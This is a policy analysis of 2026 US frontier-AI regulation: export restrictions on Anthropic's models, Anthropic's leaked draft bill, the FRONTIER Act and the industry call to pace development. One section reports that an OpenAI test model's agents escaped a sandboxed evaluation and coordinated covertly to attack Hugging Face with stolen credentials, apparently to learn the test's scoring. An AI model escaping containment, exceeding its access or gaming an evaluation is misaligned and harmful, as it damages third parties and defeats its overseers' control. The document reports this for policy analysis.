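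Company briefings are harder to separate from the evidence of hacking, because officials first heard of it from the companies. Anthropic disclosed on 7 April that it had been discussing Mythos with the government. heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reports that Vance and Bessent had called the heads of large technology companies about a week before the release. The Wall Street Journal reports that a White House briefing helped alarm Vance before his April call, but does not say who gave it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote that the bank meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's talks with officials. The timing makes that a reasonable inference, but no official has confirmed it on record.

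By early May, officials no longer had to rely on the company. The Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased, and the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. The government probably acted so early because of the briefings and kept acting because of the model's hacking ability.

Just Security also reported speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes this less likely, since OpenAI had no such dispute. It is still possible, because OpenAI got a request and some notice while Anthropic got an order that took effect immediately.

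### Did the warnings help Anthropic or hurt it?

Alberto, in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, argues that the executive order turned Anthropic's practices into national policy. Anthropic had tested its models with the government and given Mythos to chosen partners first, and the order invited every leading developer to do the same. Alberto does not doubt Anthropic's honesty, but he thinks its warnings served its commercial interests because "this technology is so powerful it might be dangerous" is a reason both to regulate and to invest.

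There is some evidence for this. Top officials urged banks to use Mythos to find their own weaknesses, according to the Miami Herald, and federal agencies prepared to adopt it. It is unusual for the Treasury to recommend a product that most people are not allowed to buy. But Alberto misreads one part of the order. He believes that developers who submit to review become "trusted partners" and that other developers are left with second-class status. In the order, the trusted partners are the organisations that get to use a model early, so the clause divides customers more directly than it divides developers.

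Alberto wrote before the Commerce letter. After it, Jon Decker, who runs a conservative advocacy group, offered the opposite reading in a Washington Examiner opinion article. *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026) argues that Anthropic begged for government intervention and then suffered it. Decker quotes a Trump official who told Politico that a company cannot say its product "might destroy the world" and expect the government to stay away. "They’re politically naive," the official said. Decker wrongly describes the request to OpenAI as an export control, but he is right that Anthropic was the first company to have its models restricted.

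Both readings can be partly true, because a company may help to create a policy and then lose control of it. The June restrictions fit Decker's reading better. Anthropic lost its best product three days after launching it. It had asked for the government to be able to block unsafe models through a public process set by law, but it received a confidential letter. OpenAI lost 13 days of general sales. Both companies could keep selling their older models, which reduced their losses.

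Foreign customers fared worse than American ones. The order targeted them, and they were the last to regain access. The approvals of 26 June went to American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners when it announced the end of the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the sudden withdrawal had weakened allies' cyber defences. Foreign banks and hospitals that relied on these models had no part in the dispute or say in how it ended. They also had a new reason to consider Chinese open-weight models, which US officials cannot shut off.

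The June restrictions did not apply to smaller developers, which may have gained a few customers while Fable was unavailable. The framework that followed is a better test of the capture argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and on 4 August the White House presented the finished version to them and a few other large companies but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that those present could not scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely partly on memory. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described concern that companies left out of the meeting would not join a scheme they knew too little about, and Nolan (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy.

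This gave the largest developers an advantage that no compute threshold or exemption can remove, because they had read the rules. The practical harm is probably modest so far. The framework is voluntary and covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities, according to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026). It does not cover open-weight developers, although Alberto had expected the order to squeeze them out. It would affect a small closed developer only once that developer reached the frontier. In the worked example above, a 30-day wait would then cost the start-up about 8% of its annual revenue and the large developer about 0.4%.

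The final text also contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. That omission looks more like corrosive capture than a barrier to entry. Companies had sent back changes to the draft, but it is not known whether any asked for the omission, and an administration that disliked regulation might have left the process out on its own.

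### Three company heads agree on outside testing

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan for regulating frontier models. Amodei and Altman had published theirs within the previous five weeks, and Axios noted how similar the three plans were. All three men proposed having outsiders test frontier models before release and creating a US-led body that could set standards and limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. They also proposed exempting less capable models from the rules.

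Amodei, Hassabis and Altman disagreed about who should have final authority. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block releases as soon as it was established. Hassabis proposed a body like FINRA, which the American securities industry funds and the government oversees. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman had called government approval before release "disastrous" 14 months earlier. He now returned to OpenAI's 2023 comparison with nuclear inspection and suggested an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

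All three cited national security, especially hacking and biological weapons. The timing suggests they also wanted predictability. Washington had just restricted two companies' models without published criteria, and companies can plan for a predictable test more easily than for a letter on a Friday evening. In May, people at leading AI companies had told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). On this reading, the companies wanted rules to protect them from the government more than from their competitors.

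Axios noted that certification would still be harder for start-ups than for these three companies, though this would affect only start-ups that reached the frontier. Hassabis's body would be the easiest to capture because the companies it judged would pay for it. Amodei's agency would not rely on their money, but it would openly hold the power that Lutnick had improvised, so much would depend on how the law defined a dangerous model and who could appeal.

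## Anthropic's proposal for a federal AI law

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block dangerous AI models. Four months later Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers, and safety advocates complained that the bill would make such models harder to stop. On most points it was weaker than both Anthropic's June proposal and the main bill before Congress.

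### What Anthropic proposed in June

On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the law was falling behind AI. Congress can take several years to pass a law, but Amodei expected powerful AI, which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer".

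He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the dangers to write precise rules, so Anthropic settled on transparency laws such as SB 53. Mythos had since shown that AI could find software flaws on a large scale, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. He now wanted rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory testing and government power to stop or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

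Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its Advanced AI Framework, published with the essay. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. At the prices assumed earlier for SB 53, that much computation costs only about $14 million, so many start-ups could cross the threshold, but the revenue and spending tests exempt them. The spending test also covers rich companies with little revenue, which closes a gap in SB 53.

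Covered developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to the unredacted version and to their best models. The evaluator would publish its own view of the risks. Anthropic worried about "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund and exploring whether to license them.

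Anthropic offered lawmakers several options for blocking models. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release more models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. It could do so if the developer had skipped a required evaluation, or if the evaluator or the developer itself found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse of these powers, lawmakers could make the agency go to court, forbid it to rely on its own view of the risk, or require it to treat equally capable models alike.

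This left the hardest choice open, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a web page with the same title as the essay, said the blocking power should go beyond both current law and the proposals then in Congress. It also said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework.

### A "DMV for AI"

In mid-August the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. He said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had predicted Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker's account is hearsay, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei said.

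Sacks repeated his accusation of regulatory capture and separately argued that models would wait in long queues for approval while China, under no such constraint, caught up. Fortune reported that he called any agency that regulated AI "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller competitors. He pointed to the exemptions for companies with low revenue or cheaper models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running it takes so much computing, but said this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist.

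The framework mostly supports his view. Suppose its tests, evaluators and reports cost $20 million a year, four times the figure in the earlier example. Anthropic's sales in August were reportedly running at $65 billion a year, so it would pay 0.03% of that. A company that had just passed $500 million in annual sales would pay 4%, about 130 times Anthropic's share, and a ten-person start-up would pay nothing. The rules would favour the largest companies over those that have just become large, but a business with half a billion dollars in sales could afford to comply.

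The exemption in Anthropic's proposal would spare a ten-person start-up the paperwork. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, missed this in *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a July opinion article in the Washington Examiner. He wrote that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford independent testing and that a start-up of that size could not cope with the paperwork.

The framework does not require a permit for each model. The agency would act when it found a violation, and a developer could have to wait only then. The idea of a queue comes partly from Amodei's own comparison with the aviation regulator, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them.

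Sacks and Miller have a better case on open-weight models. One ground for blocking a model is the risk that remains after counting its active safeguards, and users of an open-weight model can remove those safeguards. A large developer's open-weight model could therefore be blocked when an equally capable closed model would be allowed. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, but the framework's duties for developers include no separate provisions for them.

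### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress was the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It came out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft the two had released in early June, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

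According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override of state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking ability had persuaded her to support the draft. A demonstrated ability seems to have influenced her, and the White House that spring, more than a forecast of superintelligence did.

The bill would set heavier duties for larger developers, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also let the government stop the release of risky models. In exchange, states would lose some of their power over frontier AI. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws on model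 development for three years.

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a separate bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to sources, it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. So Anthropic was circulating its draft while both chambers were still deciding what a federal law should contain.

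### The leaked bill, clause by clause

Politico reported on the draft bill on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it "represents the proposals" in the June framework. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the main clauses, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares several of them with the FRONTIER Act.

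| Clause | Whom it burdens | Against the June framework | Against the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government may block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The public, which bears slower or smaller risks | Weaker, because of the word "imminent" | Weaker when combined with the court test |
| Evaluators register but need no licence, and developers may pay them | Careful evaluators, who may lose work to lenient ones | Weaker | Weaker |
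| Evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours | Evaluators | Stricter, since the framework gave them no deadline | Hard to rank, since the FRONTIER Act also requires prompt incident reports |
| The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court before a model is blocked | The government | Weaker, since a court was only one option in June | Weaker |
| Federal law overrides state laws on frontier AI | States, and residents who rely on their laws | Weaker | Weaker, because states also lose the power to suspend a model |

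Anthropic's draft takes its harm thresholds from SB 53, the California law that uses them to define which dangers a company must plan for and disclose. The draft uses them to define which dangers the government may stop. As a result, the same figures that make for a fairly broad disclosure law would give the government only a narrow blocking power.

The word "imminent" narrows it further. In June, Anthropic had mentioned imminent risk only as a reason for emergency action before a court could rule. A "significant" risk was enough for ordinary remedies. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon over the next year poses a significant risk, but a judge might not call that risk imminent. The same goes for a model that deceives its developers, if nobody knows when it might do serious harm.

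AI agents hacked or probed other systems in several incidents that summer, but Politico noted that none appeared to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law could still apply to similar models because its test concerns future harm, but government lawyers would have to convince a judge that something far worse than those incidents was about to happen.

The clause on evaluators departs most clearly from the essay. Amodei had written that private evaluators should be "authorized and inspected by the government". Under the bill, they could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That condition rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits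 available at the lowest possible price point". Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants need licences and regulators inspect their work. Anthropic had described this problem in June and proposed remedies, so their omission from the bill was hardly due to ignorance of the danger.

An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. This is the one reported clause that is plainly tougher than the framework, which asked only that developers report serious incidents within 15 days. However, the 72 hours begin when the evaluator finishes its assessment, so a slow assessment delays the warning. The duty would also be of little use if developers chose a lenient evaluator, which would seldom find anything to report.

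If the department did receive a warning, it would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for an order blocking the model and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. The judge would weigh the evidence afresh, deciding every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

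The draft also bars any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model, apparently in response to the commerce secretary's letter in June. But that letter relied on export control law, which Anthropic later said its bill would not replace. If the bar doesn't cover export controls, an administration that disliked the court's standard could send another letter. If it does, the bill would take away a power that the government has already used.

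The last clause would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It would leave child safety laws in place. Hashim found this much like the FRONTIER Act's approach, except that Anthropic's text would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably leave courts with less power to restrict frontier models than they have today.

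The override would matter less if federal officials could strengthen the rules later. In June Anthropic wanted an agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covered, and thought it might also update other guidance. The October draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could toughen these rules. Amodei's argument was that Congress is too slow for AI. Hashim noted that Jack Clark thought full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year and called the draft's rigidity "indefensible", a judgment that is right if Anthropic's own forecast is correct.

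Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It has good rules on protecting models from theft, and it addresses containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. The part on automated research is the closest the draft comes to the fear of superintelligence, but the risks that could justify blocking a model are biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control.

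### The backlash and Anthropic's reply

Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) used his phrase to sum up the reaction. Safety advocates, who had often defended Anthropic, thought its bill gave the government too little power over AI, whereas Sacks thought the company wanted the government to have too much.

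Opponents of corporate power objected more fundamentally to Anthropic's role in drafting the law. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accused Anthropic of trying to write its own laws and urged readers to reject every AI company's proposals. These included OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June, which Khan (2026) examined in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Merchant's worry is reasonable, because whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else argues about. But his objection would apply equally to a much stricter bill.

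Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices when policymakers wanted to see its ideas in legal form. The draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted.

He conceded the most on state laws. He called the wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would rewrite it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds. He defended a demanding court test for blocking as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

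Cimino compared the blocking procedure with the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order before the employer can respond. He also argued that AI needs the faster procedure more than a factory does, because some AI mistakes might be impossible to undo. He proposed instead letting the government take a model down first and having the company challenge the decision quickly in court. That would protect the public better in an emergency, though an official with a grudge could still make a company lose weeks of sales.

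Anthropic had not released a revised draft by early December 2026, and Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Senate bill.

### Which kind of capture the draft supports

The draft does not support Sacks's accusation. It would make models hard to block and evaluators easy to satisfy for every frontier developer, including OpenAI and Google. A company that wanted the government to obstruct its rivals would seek the reverse. None of the reported clauses puts a new burden on small companies, and the override would free some of them from the lighter duties they have under SB 53.

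Corrosive capture describes the text of Anthropic's October bill much better. Anthropic had published a framework in June and told Congress not to override state laws with anything weaker. It had also funded a political group with a similar position. By Anthropic's own standard, Congress should have rejected the bill.

Anthropic may have been protecting itself from the government rather than from regulation in general. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". That motive would explain the court test, and perhaps the ban on new standards, since hostile officials could use either power selectively. It might even explain why evaluators need no licence. But it does not explain why developers should pay their own evaluators, because the common fund Anthropic proposed in June would have kept evaluators separate from both the companies and the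 White House. It also does not explain the limits on states, since federal officials, not states, had taken the models offline.

Anthropic also has an ordinary commercial reason to prefer weaker rules, and either motive would lead it to propose much the same bill. Neither would count as capture under the strict test unless Congress adopted the weaker text. So far the company has circulated a draft and, under pressure, promised to change part of it.

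Anthropic's influence on the Senate bill may matter more. Newsquawk (2026) reported in one line that autumn that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. It attributed this to sources who spoke to Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, and did not say what the disagreements were. If Anthropic was resisting rules it thought too strict, this would be the best evidence yet of corrosive capture in Washington, but if it was holding out for stronger rules, the accusation would fail.

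## The companies' call to slow down and the antitrust question

About a month before Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, Dario Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down together. Competitors who agree to produce less are usually breaking antitrust law, so he wanted the government's help. This gave critics a new version of the capture argument, that the companies are using fear of superintelligence to form a legal cartel.

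### From the Hugging Face attack to the call for pacing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model when the model's agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), the agents took 17,600 actions over two and a half days and used stolen credentials to get into four services. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

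On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI progress without stopping development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. According to the AI Daily Brief, the attack on Hugging Face was almost certainly the main catalyst for the statement.

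Many critics told the signatories they could just stop. Others, including the policy analyst Adam Thierer, objected to leading labs seeking constraints on the whole sector and doubted that China would obey them. Dean Ball defended the statement as preparation for a problem that might never arrive, like getting ready for a storm with a 50% chance of coming. A company that stopped alone would mostly hand its lead to a competitor, so the signatories had a reason to want a joint effort. But this does not explain why such senior people proposed no date or criteria for slowing down.

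On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives" and that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance above 10% within ten years. These were personal judgements, and Coxon had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months. But he gave up his job to make the warning, and Hubinger criticised the industry while working in it.

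Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had done little economic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a forecast that nobody can check before 2027.

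He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
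3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately. It does not slow development by itself, but evaluators inside the companies could check whether the companies kept a later promise to slow down.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis said within hours that they agreed. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier" but didn't commit OpenAI to any particular limit.

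Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification.

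Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category, because developers would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject safety as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, since engineers competing on price might do dangerous work. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

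A shared safety standard is easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to limit output. If developers agree on how to test models for hacking ability, each can still build as fast as it likes, and the first to pass can sell first. If they also agree to release only one new model a year, they have limited output, whatever their reasons.

Some schemes combine a standard and a limit. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its competitors then stop developing similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides on its own to stop, the legal risk is low because the companies have no agreement. The risk is higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and highest if the companies make a formal pact with each other. The companies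 would want firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, but these would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Amodei acknowledged the problem, writing that for antitrust reasons it would help if the US government would "mediate or at least enable" the discussions. Companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

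They may not need anything so broad. Felstead suggested in an earlier Lawfare article that Congress could model protection for safety work on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, could also announce that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

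A law that required developers to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Congress would also decide how much to slow down, whereas a broad exemption would let the companies decide. Felstead opposes giving AI labs a general exemption because competitors could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that a new suit accused the four companies (SpaceXAI is Musk's) of harming paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development. Publicly agreeing with an essay is weak evidence of such coordination, and Altman's specific promise concerned evaluators. But antitrust plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, so even a weak case gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against further talks.

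### Who would gain from a joint limit

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is meant to reassure companies that fear falling behind competitors, but a critic would expect a cartel to offer its members the same assurance.

Whether a limit preserves the ranking depends on its design. Suppose that a follower is four months behind the leader and that, without a limit, both improve at the same steady rate:

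| Limit | Effect on the four-month lead |
|---|---|
| None | The lead stays at four months. |
| Every developer halves its rate of progress | The follower needs eight months to reach the leader's present level, so the lead doubles. |
| Only the leader halves its rate | The follower catches up in eight months. |
| Nobody may go beyond the leader's present level | The follower catches up in four months. |

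Halving every company's rate of improvement suits the leader best, because the follower takes twice as long to close the same gap in ability. Both companies might also save money. If each spends $10 billion a year training new models and the limit lets them train half as many, each could save up to $5 billion without losing customers to the other's better model. Neither could safely cut that spending alone. Customers would get slower improvement and perhaps higher prices.

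A ceiling on capability has the opposite effect, because competitors soon match the leader's best product, and the leader can then keep customers only by charging less or serving them better. A limit that applied only to the leading American developers would also help every developer it didn't cover, including Chinese companies that are only months behind.

By most accounts, Anthropic was the leader in September. Amodei's second step called for limits on the rate of progress, which is the version more likely to suit a leader. However, someone who feared losing control of fast-improving AI would also ask for limits on the rate of progress that applied to everyone.

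Slowing down may also save the companies less money than it appears to. According to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A slowdown would not cancel those contracts, though Anthropic could use some of the computing to serve customers instead of training new models.

### Critics who distrust the companies

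Several critics wanted AI regulated but didn't want the companies to do it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. But he argues that this concern comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Altman had just said that OpenAI would postpone its own.

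Karpf mainly criticizes the plan for embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose severe fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn much less than the engineers they work alongside, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have also invested in Anthropic. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed.

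Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and in June Amodei had asked for an agency that could block models. But Karpf is right to ask who would pay the evaluators, because under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, developers could pay their own.

The arrangement Anthropic announced in October is only a partial answer. Six METR employees got access similar to what Anthropic's staff have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. METR's detailed account of the Hugging Face attack shows that it will publish findings that embarrass a leading company. Still, Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, and METR cannot fine the company.

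Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They do not reject safety talks between the companies, and discuss how to structure them until Washington has better leadership. Miller's view that existing law already allows much joint safety work supports their objection, since it makes a broad exemption harder to justify. Felstead would reply that existing law may still forbid a binding agreement to slow down, and that fear of lawsuits can deter even lawful cooperation.

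More evidence of danger will not win these critics over, because they already want AI regulated and each new accident gives them another reason to distrust the companies. Basu notes that in late September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent regulator that could impose real penalties would answer most of the critics' objections.

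### Critics who doubt the alarm

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, describe the reaction to Coxon as "mass panic" and ask why politicians do not use existing laws. They suggest that the companies may want to slow down because they are spending so much money. They also cite reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards organisation, and call this "cartelization".

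That word is premature. A standards organisation can be lawful if it leaves its members free to compete on speed, though it would also give them a convenient place to agree on more than standards. The financial motive is plausible, since the companies' costs are enormous and a joint slowdown might reduce them. But OpenAI postponed a public share sale, which a company desperate for cash would be reluctant to do, although it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

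Wimbish and Dayen themselves mention a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's agents had attacked the RubyGems service two months before they attacked Hugging Face. These attacks show that developers had lost control of some agents, though not that AI will kill everyone.

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson in The Alpena News, makes the most detailed case. Erickson thinks the best evidence against Amodei is Amodei's own remark about antitrust. In his view, Amodei wanted federal officials to take part because the companies could not otherwise lawfully discuss how fast each would move. David Sacks had reached the same conclusion, telling the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". But Amodei's remark is evidence that he knew the law and was open about it, and companies planning to collude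 secretly would be unlikely to ask officials to attend.

Erickson also objects that Amodei asked for audits, whose fixed cost favours large companies, but not for liability, which grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. Amodei answered in his second essay, published on 30 November, that new rules should not weaken existing liability and that complying with them should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Erickson's point about audits is also weakened by Anthropic's June proposal, which exempted companies with low revenue and research spending.

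Much of Erickson's column is about money. The first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups receive grants from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, through a fund that directs his giving. Coxon once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, who has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. Erickson concludes that Anthropic's owners are paying for the movement that demands the company be regulated.

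These ties justify asking how independent the safety groups are, but they are poor evidence of a plan to profit, because some of the movement wants to stop companies from developing more capable AI, which would destroy much of the value of Anthropic's shares. Erickson also reports that 76% of a sample of accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign, but that means little on a website with users all over the world.

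His fear for open-weight models is better founded. He expects Washington to preserve the closed companies' lead over Meta's open models, which he puts at about four months. If regulators slowed everyone's progress equally, that lead would last longer, as in the table above. In July Amodei had rejected a ban on open-weight models and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because such tests could be harder for open models to pass.

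### What Washington did

The administration was unsympathetic, calling the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to protect themselves from competitors. It responded with a voluntary accord, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

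The outside auditor partly matches Amodei's first step, but none of the four layers limits the speed of development. The meetings give the companies an official forum to discuss standards, but a voluntary accord does not exempt them from the Sherman Act.

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had refused to cooperate despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei's third step therefore had little support from Trump, although Amodei later praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

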